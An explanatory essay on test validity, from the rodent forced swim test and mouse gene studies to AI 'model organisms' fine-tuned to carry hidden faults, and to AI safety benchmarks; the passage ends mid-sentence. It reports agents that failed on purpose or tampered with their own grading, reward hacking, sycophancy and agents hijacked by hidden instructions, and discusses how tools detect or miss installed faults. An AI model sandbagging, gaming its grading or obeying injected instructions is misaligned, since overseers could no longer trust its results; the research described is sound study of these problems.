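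The timing is also wrong. *Investigation of Potential Therapeutic Effects of New Rapid-Acting Antidepressant Drugs* notes that the test can detect a drug after a single dose, although most patients must take antidepressants for weeks before they improve. Willner's criterion of face validity requires the drugs to work only, or work better, after repeated doses. The change a single dose causes in the animal may be an early step towards recovery in people or a separate effect of the drug. The animals in these screening tests are also healthy, so the drug has no disease to treat.

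Tests chosen for their response to known drugs favour more drugs of the same kind. Suppose aspirin were the only known headache remedy and researchers screened new compounds by their effect on blood clotting. The test would reliably detect aspirin, because aspirin also slows clotting. But it would also pass blood thinners that do nothing for headaches, and it would miss paracetamol, which relieves headaches with little effect on clotting.

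The same thing can happen to a test that is right most of the time. If 50 of 100 useful antidepressants work like existing drugs and 50 work in a new way, a test that detects 90% of the familiar kind and 10% of the new kind passes 45 and 5 respectively. Nine out of ten drugs that reach patients are then of the familiar kind. If researchers later use these drugs to check the test, it will seem to detect 82% of useful drugs (45 × 0.9 plus 5 × 0.1, divided by 50), when it really detected 50%. These figures are invented, but early screening researchers did want tests to recognise drug classes. Belzung and Lemoine cite criteria from 1964 that required a test's response to be typical of a well-defined class of chemicals and did not mention patients.

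Researchers have argued over what floating means since the test appeared. Porsolt interpreted it as despair. Hawkins and colleagues accepted the test as a way to find antidepressants but argued that rats learn to float because it saves energy. They observed that rats defecated less on the second day, a sign that the rats were less afraid, perhaps because the experimenter had rescued them the day before. *Coping with the Forced Swim Stressor* recounts that Porsolt conceded the procedure is "not a model for depression in the rat" but maintained that it reflects some aspects of depressed mood. Even so, about 70% of researchers who publish swim-test studies interpret floating as depression-like behaviour.

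The evidence supports some use of the forced swim test to screen for compounds that resemble existing antidepressants. It gives much less support to the claim that a gene-edited mouse is depressed if it floats for longer. The effect of antidepressants on floating cannot establish that claim, just as aspirin's effect on clotting does not make clotting a measure of pain.

### One set of gene data, two conclusions

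Similarity between an animal and a patient can be hard to judge even when researchers measure it in thousands of genes. *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (Seok, Warren and colleagues, 2013) compared the activity of human genes during severe inflammation with that of the corresponding genes in mouse models. People's genes responded in much the same way to inflammation from different causes, but the responses in the mouse models did not resemble those in people, or even one another. For the genes whose activity changed significantly in people, the changes in mice matched the human changes almost at random, with an R² (the square of the correlation) between 0.0 and 0.1.

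*Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (Takao and Miyakawa, 2014) reanalysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. It compared only genes that had changed significantly in both people and mice, and found strong correlations.

An invented example shows how much the choice of genes matters. The numbers are changes in gene activity, and a gene counts as changed if its activity rises or falls by at least 1.

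| Gene | Change in people | Change in mice |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +3 |
| B | +3 | +2 |
| C | −2 | −3 |
| D | −3 | −2 |
| E | +6 | −0.8 |
| F | −6 | +0.8 |
| G | +5 | +0.6 |
| H | −5 | −0.6 |
| I | +0.2 | −4 |
| J | −0.2 | +4 |

| Genes compared | Correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Changed in people (A to H) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Changed in both (A to D) | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Changed in mice (A to D, I and J) | 0.58 | 0.33 |

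Genes E to H change greatly in people and barely at all in mice, so they are the clearest cases of the mouse failing to match people. Seok and colleagues' rule includes such genes, while Takao and Miyakawa's rule removes them. The choice of statistic widens the gap between the two results. Seok and colleagues reported R², which is only 0.10 for a modest correlation of 0.32, whereas Takao and Miyakawa reported a rank correlation without squaring it.

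Takao and Miyakawa's result still shows that genes that change in both species tend to change in the same direction. Their rule does not require this, and if mouse genes rose and fell at random, the correlation would be close to zero even among the selected genes. But researchers usually turn to mice before they know what happens in patients, so they cannot select only genes that change in both. They have a list of genes that changed in mice, as in the last row of the table, and want to know how many will do the same in people.

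*Defining the optimal animal model for translational research using gene set enrichment analysis* attributes the contradiction to a lack of standard methods and to subjective filtering of genes, and it compares groups of related genes instead. Comparisons of groups can look more favourable. In *Transcriptional Response in a Sepsis Mouse Model Reflects Transcriptional Response in Sepsis Patients*, mouse cells exposed to LPS, a component of bacteria, changed the activity of genes associated with inflammation and sepsis. This is compatible with poor agreement on individual genes, because two species can activate the same pathway through different genes. For a drug that blocks one protein, the overall correlation matters less than whether that protein's gene behaves like A or like E.

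### AI models trained to have a fault

AI researchers have borrowed the term "model organism" for a language model that they deliberately train to have a fault. They usually fine-tune a finished model, which means they train it further on a small set of examples focused on the fault. The examples may be conversations in which an assistant shows the unwanted behaviour, or artificial documents that describe it. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that shows the fault.

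Researchers install a fault in a model mainly so that they know the right answer when they test a method for finding hidden faults. If the method finds nothing, it has failed. When it finds nothing in an ordinary model, it may have missed a fault or there may be none to find.

Researchers also use model organisms to test treatments. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, used 108 of them to study consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar answers when a question is rephrased or when it answers several times. They chose installed faults because the truth about natural ones is often unknown and other influences are hard to control. The training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task, but it usually increased sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong. Depending on the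 method, 12% to 42% of runs reduced sycophancy.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses faults that vary with the wording of a question and strengthens stable ones. If so, the effect on a natural fault depends on how stable that fault is, which a researcher cannot learn from a model given its fault by fine-tuning. They also excluded runs in which the initial training failed to produce the fault, so their results cover only models that acquired it.

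### Damage from installing the fault

Editing an animal's gene can alter the activity of other genes, and fine-tuning can likewise change more than the intended behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that researchers should check that the fault is present, that the model has kept its general abilities, and that its outputs and inner workings still look natural. They compare each altered model with the original.

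| Criterion | Measurement | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Fault installed | How often the model shows the fault when the trigger is present and when it is absent | Often with the trigger, rarely without it |
| General ability kept | Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and ratings on MT-Bench, a test of conversation | Same as the original model |
| Natural reasoning | How often an AI judge can tell the organism's reasoning on maths problems from the original model's | 50%, no better than guessing |
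| Natural activations | Share of words decoded from the change in activations that relate to the fault | 0% |

For the last measurement, Wang and colleagues ran the organism and the original model on 10,000 passages unrelated to the fault. They averaged the difference in activations, the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes text, and converted it into words. If the words still reveal the fault, the training has left an obvious trace. A tool that finds this trace may be useless for a fault that arose in another way.

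Wang and colleagues applied the criteria to two published collections of model organisms. One contains models that follow a hidden rule when advising whether to buy a car. In a sample of 80, conversation scores had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and natural reasoning scores to 46.7%. The models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", and one gave no reason even when asked for one. The other collection, from *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), contains models with harmless quirks, such as believing false facts about baking cakes or mentioning Italian food whenever they discuss cooking. Wang and colleagues' results for this collection included the following.

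| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Judge recognises the reasoning | Decoded words that reveal the quirk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.6% | 5.34 | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Cake facts, DPO within the original training | 39.3% | 5.59 | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| Cake facts, conversations plus unrelated chat | 37.2% | 3.85 | 57.7% | 0.0% |
| Cake facts, artificial documents | 38.6% | 5.24 | 49.8% | 22.5% |
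| Italian food, documents plus unrelated text | 36.4% | 3.67 | 58.4% | 0.3% |

Different ways of training a fault into a model cause different kinds of damage, which a check for the fault alone would miss. The model trained on documents about cakes still converses well, but more than a fifth of the words decoded from its activations relate to baking. The model trained on conversations mixed with unrelated chat has no such trace in its activations but is much worse at conversation.

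Wang and colleagues then examined whether the damage affects how easily researchers can find the fault. They used the logit lens, a tool that converts a model's intermediate activations into the words those activations make most likely. Across 19 of the quirky models, the tool assigned more probability to quirk-related words in models with higher MMLU scores. The rank correlation was +0.76, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.39 to 0.92. The correlation was +0.61 with conversation scores and +0.58 with natural reasoning scores. All three correlations compare models that have the same quirk.

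The less damaged models were easier to read, which is surprising because one might expect a clumsily installed fault to be easier to find. Among the models with a habit of mentioning submarines, the three trained with DPO gave the quirk-related words four to five times as much probability as the two trained on example conversations, though even the highest probability was below 0.1%.

The correlation of +0.76 also comes from one of four set-ups. When Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the difference between the organism and the original model, the correlation with MMLU was only +0.16. They also tried an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its correlation with MMLU was −0.08 when they used the comparison with the original model and −0.31 when they did not, and neither was statistically significant. The MMLU scores varied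 little, from 35.5% to 42.8%, on a test where guessing gives 25%.

The training method explains most of the link between MMLU score and how readable a quirk is. When a DPO model is paired at random with a model trained on examples or documents, the DPO model has the higher MMLU score about 90% of the time and the more readable quirk about 96% of the time, after adjustment for the type of quirk. The two measures could therefore correlate even if DPO preserves ability and makes quirks readable for separate reasons. To show that damage itself hides a quirk, researchers would have to vary the damage while keeping the training method fixed.

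The car-buying models show that such a correlation can mislead. Every AI agent that tried to work out the hidden rules did better on models with higher general ability, including an agent that used no interpretability tool and saw only ten of the model's correct yes-or-no answers. The model's general ability could not have influenced those ten answers. Wang and colleagues traced the correlation to the simplicity of the rules, because a simple rule is easier to guess and also does less damage to the model's general ability when researchers install it. Once they adjusted for simplicity, the correlations largely disappeared.

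They avoided this problem by retraining each of the 80 models with DPO on the same rule and comparing the changes. Models whose general ability recovered more also became easier to read with the logit lens, and changes in the four validation scores explained a further 25% of the variation in the agents' success. The logit lens was the only one of the nine tools and baselines they tried that had a robust link. This is better evidence than the 19 quirky models provide because the rule stays the same within each pair, but it is still correlational, as they acknowledge.

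In a third experiment, Wang and colleagues gave a larger model one of three medical biases and had an AI auditor investigate 163 versions. Versions with a bias about women revealed less when they kept more of their conversational ability (correlation −0.40), while versions with a bias about Asian patients revealed more when they kept more of their medical accuracy (+0.49). Damage can therefore change an audit's result in either direction, so researchers cannot correct for it by assuming that damaged organisms are always too easy or always too hard to audit.

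They recommend reducing it instead, by using DPO and then averaging the organism's weights with those of the original model. In one case, a version that kept 80% of the change still showed the bias as often as before. But averaging makes the organism more like a model without the fault, and nobody knows how closely a model with a natural fault would resemble a model without it. Wang and colleagues concede that their criteria are only stand-ins for realism.

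### How much the training recipe matters

Szablewski and colleagues built their collection to test whether the way researchers install a quirk affects how easily a tool can find it. They trained 61 models from two original models of about a billion parameters, covering three quirks and seven training methods. Since a quirk that appears more often is easier to notice, they adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In the most realistic method, they added the quirk to the data for one stage of the model's original training instead of fine-tuning the finished model.

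Large differences remained. Models with the realistic training had the lowest or second-lowest scores with activation oracles and with steering, a technique that amplifies the change in activations to bring out the quirk. Otherwise, which training method was easiest or hardest depended on the quirk, the tool and the original model. Chance in training probably didn't cause the differences, because changing the order of the training data had little effect in the one family where this was tested.

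They also trained 96 "student" models on the answers of the quirky ones. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of trials on the directly trained models but in only 16.3% on the students, although both kinds of model showed the quirk about equally often. For students whose teachers had learned the quirk through DPO, the rate was 5.6%. This may be because directly trained models pick up the unnatural style of the data that researchers write to install a quirk, while students are trained only on answers in a model's ordinary style.

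Both papers examined a submarine model with the realistic training. Szablewski and colleagues found it among the hardest to read when they used activation oracles and steering, with the original model for comparison. Wang and colleagues, who applied the logit lens without a comparison, found it the easiest of its family. How hard an organism is to read therefore depends on the method, and one tool's success on it does not show how well other tools would do.

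Mixing unrelated text into the training data is a common way to make model organisms more realistic, but it had no consistent effect on how easy the quirk was to find. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two and made little difference in four. Wang and colleagues found that mixing in chat made the reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons of medical models, because the model organisms picked up the chat data's style.

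Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on organisms from several training methods and reporting how often each organism shows its fault. Their evidence is limited because the models are small and a fondness for Italian food is very different from deception. The tools also worked best when researchers could compare the organism with the original model, which is often impossible for a deployed system because its developers have no fault-free version.

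### Faults that nobody installed

The strongest objection to AI model organisms is that natural faults may be stored differently from implanted ones. Szablewski and colleagues expect faults that enter earlier in training to be harder to detect, because more later learning builds on them. They tested only one late stage of training, so this remains a prediction.

Researchers can also produce faults less directly. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving risky financial advice, begins to behave harmfully in unrelated situations. Africa and Mani produced sycophancy even less directly, by training models on arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. Some of the models then confirmed wrong answers too, although the training data contained no examples of this. The researchers still chose the data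 to bring about the fault, so these cases lie between an installed fault and a natural one.

Other faults have appeared in systems that nobody trained to produce them. In the logs that Kirgis and colleagues read, for example, some agents failed on purpose or tampered with their own grading. Faults like the ones researchers install therefore also occur naturally, which supports the face validity of the model organisms. Construct validity would require that the same internal process produce the installed and the natural faults, and the logs do not show whether it does.

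Willner's third criterion is even harder to apply. Psychiatrists could give animals drugs that were already known to help patients. AI researchers have few detection methods known to work on natural faults, so they cannot check whether a model organism responds to the methods that work. They could start with a fault that developers discover by other means, such as reading logs, and test whether the tools that do best on model organisms also detect that fault in the model where it arose.

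Until researchers have done this for a range of faults, a tool's failure on a model given a fault is often more informative than its success. If the tool misses a fault that researchers installed, they have little reason to trust it when it finds nothing in a deployed model. If it finds the fault, it may have relied on a trace that only the installation leaves. Failure can also mislead, because the training that installed the fault may have damaged the model in a way that hides the fault from that particular tool.

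## Whether an AI benchmark measures the ability it names

A benchmark can score every answer correctly and still measure something other than the ability it names. For example, a set of maths problems written as long, convoluted stories may rank AI models mainly by how well they read. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can check a personality test against a direct measurement of personality. They call a property that can't be measured directly a construct. Reasoning, bias and safety are constructs in this sense, unlike height, which anyone can measure with a tape.

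### Agreement, separation and format

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the core of construct validity to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Scores on tests of the same construct should agree (convergent validity), and scores on tests of different constructs should agree less (discriminant validity). AI developers use MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024 to measure mathematical reasoning, so models that do well on one of these benchmarks should tend to do well on the others.

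Two tests can also agree because they use the same format. Some people do well in multiple-choice exams whatever the subject. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which separates this effect from real agreement. Researchers measure every construct with every method and tabulate the correlations between all the scores.

Suppose researchers test many AI models on maths and law, once with multiple-choice questions and once with written answers that an AI judge grades. The correlations below are invented.

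| | Maths, multiple choice | Maths, written | Law, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, written | 0.50 | | |
| Law, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.20 | |
| Law, written | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The two maths tests correlate at 0.50, as do the two law tests, so tests of the same ability agree moderately well. A maths test and a law test correlate at only 0.20 when their formats differ, which suggests that the two abilities are distinct. But they correlate at 0.60 when their formats match. A shared format produces more agreement than a shared subject, so the scores depend heavily on something other than maths or law.

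In a simple model that reproduces these numbers, each score is the sum of four independent parts: a general ability that helps on every test, the ability the test is named after, skill with the format, and a remainder specific to the test. These account for 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 of the variance, so only 30% of the variance in a maths score comes from ability specific to maths. The correlation between two tests is the sum of the parts they share, which is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 for the same subject in different formats, 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 for different subjects in the same format, and 0.2 when the tests share only general ability.

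Researchers who had only the multiple-choice tests would see the correlation of 0.60 and might conclude that maths and law are almost the same ability. Giving the same test twice would not reveal the mistake, because the format would stay the same along with everything else. If the remaining variation in scores is random error, the two sets of scores would have a correlation of 0.90.

Later psychologists broadened the concept. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) draws on Samuel Messick in treating construct validity as an overarching concept that depends on many features of a test, including whether its tasks cover every important aspect of the ability and resemble real use. Michael Kane argued that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to AI benchmarks.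 Kane's principle is close to the FDA's idea of a context of use.

### What benchmark developers report

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers to find out how often developers attend to construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". An AI model then screened out papers that did not present a new benchmark, which left 522, and 29 experts narrowed these to the final 445. In a check on 50 papers, the AI screening kept eight of the nine that belonged in the review. The experts recorded how each paper defined the ability being measured, where its tasks came from, how it scored the answers and what evidence it gave for its conclusions.

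| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Scores answers at least partly by exact match | 81.3% |
| Defines the ability | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Selects at least some tasks at random | 17.1% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The last row matters because small differences between models are often due to chance. If one model scores 70% on 500 questions and another scores 73%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 percentage points, assuming the two sets of answers are independent. The 3-point lead is only slightly larger than that, so chance could easily produce it, but readers can't tell this from a ranking without error estimates.

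Many developers also use convenience samples, meaning questions chosen because they are readily available. AIME, a mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore does not predict how well it will handle large numbers, which are difficult for language models. Summaries of the review often give the share of benchmarks that use convenience samples as 27%, but the review's figures are inconsistent. The results section reports that 12.3% relied on convenience sampling alone and that "another 27.0%" used it in part, for a total of 39.3%, while the recommendations give the total as 27.0%.

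Some of the coding was also unreliable. Two experts independently coded 46 of the papers, and their answers about the sampling method overlapped by only 38% on average. They agreed on whether a paper defined its ability in 54% of cases, barely above the 50% expected if both had answered yes or no at random, so the 78.2% in the table is a rough figure at best. They agreed more often, in 80% of cases, on whether a paper included a comparison with people.

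Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems.

| Recommendation | What they found in GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | A clear definition, but no separate measurement of reading and logical reasoning |
| Measure only that ability | A calculator for the developers' own model, though not as a fixed part of the benchmark |
| Choose representative tasks | Varied problems that people checked, but no reworded versions |
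| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | New problems, so no reuse |
| Prepare for contamination | No set of questions held back from publication |
| Compare models statistically | A large sample and repeated runs with standard deviations |
| Analyse errors | No analysis |
| Justify construct validity | A comparison with other maths sets, but no account of how school maths relates to logical reasoning in general |

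They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school maths, but are less satisfied with it as a test of logical reasoning.

The review found weaknesses in almost every paper, but it measured what developers did and reported. A benchmark may be valid even if its developers never argued that it was, and a careful argument for validity can be wrong. Researchers have to compare how models score to find out whether a benchmark is valid.

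### Fifty-six benchmarks against one another

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They labeled each benchmark mostly according to its developers' description. Seventeen had one of four capability labels, such as reasoning or knowledge, and 39 had one of seven safety labels, such as refusal or bias. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat the median model and four whose rankings depended on whether models used the expected answer format. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if both benchmarks rank the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

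Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked the models similarly. Safety benchmarks often did not, and many same-label pairs for refusal, safety detection and bias had correlations near or below zero. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety.

Apart from those for summarisation, capability benchmarks with different labels agreed on model rankings as closely, on average, as those with the same label. A model's rank on a knowledge benchmark predicted its rank on a reasoning benchmark about as well as its rank on another reasoning benchmark did.

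Desai and colleagues checked these results on individual answers. They used a formula from educational testing in which the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%, and one extra unit of ability raises it to 73%. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the formula once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then used the AUC to compare how well the two versions predicted held-out answers. The AUC is the chance that a version gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one.

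If two benchmarks measure different abilities, the version with separate abilities should predict better. Among pairs of benchmarks with the same label, it raised the AUC by an average of 0.032 for safety benchmarks and 0.012 for capability benchmarks. The gain was 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark. By this measure, reasoning benchmarks differ slightly more from one another than from knowledge benchmarks. The formula assumes that each benchmark measures a single trait, but Desai and colleagues doubt that all of them do.

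Reasoning and knowledge may still be different abilities, even though the tests did not separate them. Among children aged 6 to 16, reading ability and running speed would correlate strongly because older children are better at both. Similarly, the open models in the study range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better on most tests. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of this general ability, and they suggest doing so in future work. Their result shows that the labels add little when comparing a very weak model with a very strong one, but not whether they would add more among models of similar overall strength.

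Safety benchmarks labelled ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other safety benchmarks, although the average difference in correlation was only 0.04. WMDP, one of the benchmarks of unsafe behaviour, consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so a model that knows more science will tend to look more dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions, and the scoring counted each refusal as a wrong answer. A low score can therefore mean that a model lacks the knowledge or that it declines to share it.

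The difference was clearer between refusal benchmarks, which reward models for declining harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks, which penalise them for declining harmless ones. Their average correlation was −0.42, so models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. This fits the reason developers introduced over-refusal benchmarks, which is that a model could get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything. It may also mean that both kinds of benchmark largely measure how readily a model refuses, but score it in opposite directions.

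### Format effects and the BBQ benchmark

Several bias benchmarks score gender and race separately, which allows a test close to Campbell and Fiske's design. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias, two gender scores from different benchmarks should agree more than a gender score and a race score from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the reverse, with an average correlation 0.72 higher for scores from the same benchmark. This gap may reflect differences in how the benchmarks define bias as well as differences in their format.

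They then looked for effects of format among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. In a regression that distinguished three formats (multiple choice, exact matching of free answers, and grading by an AI judge), sharing a format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a label (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they distinguished only AI judges from everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for label fell to −0.058.

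The second regression is weaker evidence than it looks. AI judges scored every refusal benchmark in this group except one multiple-choice test, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. Benchmarks that share an AI judge are nearly always refusal benchmarks, so the regression can barely separate the effect of sharing a judge from the effect of both testing refusal. The multiple-choice refusal test resembles other multiple-choice benchmarks more than other refusal benchmarks, but one test is not enough to show how much of the agreement comes from format. To find out, developers would need to write reasoning tasks graded by an AI judge and more refusal tests with fixed answers.

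The study's clearest example of a possibly mislabeled benchmark is BBQ, which is meant to measure social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may be reasoning badly. BBQ has an accuracy score and a bias score, and the accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The difference in average correlation, ignoring the sign, was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

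In a similar test, Desai and colleagues linked DecodingTrust-Fair, a fairness benchmark, to knowledge, with a difference of 0.14. The benchmark asks models to predict from a list of attributes whether a person earns more than $50,000, and lowers the score if the predictions differ by race or sex. A model that knows more about real inequality can therefore do worse. The evidence for BBQ is stronger because earlier research had already connected its accuracy score to reasoning. Desai and colleagues noticed the DecodingTrust-Fair link in the same correlations they then used to test it, which makes a positive result more likely.

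Neither result proves that the benchmark measures only reasoning or knowledge. Bias benchmarks correlate so weakly with one another that even a modest correlation with something else can be stronger. But the doubt about BBQ matters in practice, because when OpenAI and Anthropic reported bias results for recent models, BBQ accuracy was the only measure or one of two. That accuracy could rise because a model reasons better, even if it relies on stereotypes just as often when it is unsure.

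The main findings also hold for newer models. Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for models released before October 2024 and for later ones, and eight of nine results held in both groups. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was 0.21 among the older models and 0.38 among the newer ones. The ninth result, a check on an over-refusal benchmark, was in the same direction but was no longer statistically clear with half as many models.

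### Using one safety score in place of another

Wang, Han and colleagues asked whether the choice of benchmark changes which model appears safest for use in an AI agent. They ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks of agent safety. In R-Judge, a model judges whether records of other agents' actions are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so the main comparison covers the 18 models that completed all three of the other benchmarks.

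| Model | R-Judge (harmless records recognised) | InjecAgent (attacks resisted) | AgentHarm (harmful work not completed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B has the safest score of the 18 models on AgentHarm, but the worst on R-Judge and the second worst on InjecAgent. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a small model may do well because it lacks the skill to cause harm. A company that read the AgentHarm score as a sign of good judgement could choose a model that is among the easiest to hijack on InjecAgent.

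The disagreement is probably not due to the benchmarks having too few questions. When Wang, Han and colleagues split each benchmark's questions into random halves, the two halves ranked the models in nearly the same order. Each benchmark consistently measures something, but different benchmarks measure different things. Kane's principle implies that the disagreement undermines only the practice of using one benchmark's score in place of another's, and does not make any of the benchmarks invalid.

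R-Judge's headline score can also reward a program that ignores the records. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model identifies). A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, because 301 of the 571 records are unsafe. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five can tell safe from unsafe records to some degree.

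The audit also shows that a small sample can easily mislead. Among seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge seemed to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When groups of seven were drawn at random from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

To test whether safety scores merely reflect capability, Wang, Han and colleagues combined two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, into one score. This score had a correlation of 0.60 with success on a retail customer-service benchmark from the same family as τ-Bench Airline. Among models with similar knowledge, the correlations between safety scores and task success were −0.09 for R-Judge, 0.16 for InjecAgent and −0.23 for AgentHarm, none of them statistically significant. But with so few models, the study could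 reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so safety scores may still have a moderate link with task success.

AgentHarm did agree with one other measure, resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The correlation was 0.72 after the same adjustment (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). This is convergent evidence, since both tests concern harmful requests. Both also use AI judges from OpenAI, so part of the agreement could come from a shared method. The correlation was still 0.67 with a Gemini judge for AgentHarm, which suggests that the judge is not the main cause. The audit is exploratory because the researchers ran each model once and planned later stages after seeing earlier results.

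### Test questions in the training data

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. The model then gets answers right partly from memory, so its score no longer shows how it would do on new questions. This can happen even when the questions are well chosen and the scoring is correct.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of new problems, and 30% of a benchmark's problems were in its training data. If it remembers all of those, it scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72%. If every model has memorised the same 30%, all the scores rise, but the order of the models and the correlations between benchmarks stay the same, so checks for convergent and discriminant validity cannot detect the contamination. Uneven contamination can change the order. A model that can solve 50% of new problems but has memorised 40% of the benchmark would score 70%,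 ahead of an uncontaminated model that can solve 65%.

Contamination can make benchmarks seem more valid. Bean and colleagues found that roughly 40% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused earlier material. If two benchmarks contain the same old exam questions, models that have memorised the answers will do well on both, and the agreement between the scores will look like convergent validity.

A similar problem can arise even when no questions leak. When a benchmark becomes popular, developers keep the training methods that raise its score and drop the others. After enough rounds, the remaining methods suit that benchmark in particular, which Bean and colleagues regard as effectively a form of contamination.

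Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions private and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find a benchmark in their training data. A canary helps only if developers look for it and copies of the questions include it. Evaluators can also write new questions of the same kind. Models did significantly worse on new problems resembling GSM8K's, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. That inference holds only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones, which evaluators can check by giving both sets to people.

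### When a concept has many sides

Safety benchmarks may agree only weakly because safety combines several things that need not vary together. Three thermometers in the same room should agree, because one temperature causes all three readings. The Apgar score for newborn babies instead adds up five signs, including heart rate and skin colour, which need not correlate, and disagreement between two signs is no reason to discard either. Desai and colleagues use the Apgar example and point out that safety can depend on the task, the user, the setting and the standard that people apply. They do not treat low correlations as proof that the benchmarks are badly made.

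The reply is reasonable, but researchers can use it to excuse any result if they invoke it only after seeing the correlations. It also makes a single safety score harder to justify. Doctors agreed on which five signs to include in the Apgar score and how to add them up, but AI developers have no comparable agreement on the parts of safety. A benchmark that covers one part should therefore be named after that part.

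When tests of a concept disagree, researchers could find out whether the concept has several parts or a test is bad by defining the parts in advance. They might divide bias into using stereotypes when information is missing and treating equally qualified people differently, then write at least two tests of each part in different formats. If tests of the same part agree across formats and tests of different parts do not, bias has several parts and the tests measure them. If tests of the same narrow part disagree, at least one of them is probably measuring something else.

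They could also alter one trait in a model and see which scores change. For example, they could build a model organism by training a model to rely on stereotypes when a question lacks information. Its BBQ accuracy should then fall even if it reasons as well as before, which they would have to check separately. If accuracy falls just as far in a model that has only become worse at reasoning, the accuracy score alone cannot show which fault a model has. The experiment would also not show whether the score predicts what happens to real users.

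## How accurately a test predicts human outcomes

Scannell and Bosley express predictive validity as a correlation coefficient, *r*, between a test's scores and human outcomes across a large set of candidate drugs. An *r* of 1 means the scores track the outcomes perfectly, while at 0, choosing drugs by their scores is no better than choosing at random.

Scannell and Bosley exclude random error from *r*, because larger samples can reduce it. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, includes it, because a company deciding whether to believe a result has to deal with every source of error. If half the variance in a single measurement is random, including that error lowers an *r* of 0.6 to 0.6 × √0.5, or about 0.42.

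### A better test or more candidates

Suppose a company tests *n* compounds and develops the one with the highest score. Let *X* be a compound's score and *T* its true value to patients, both in standard deviations from the average. If the two are jointly normal with correlation *r*, then

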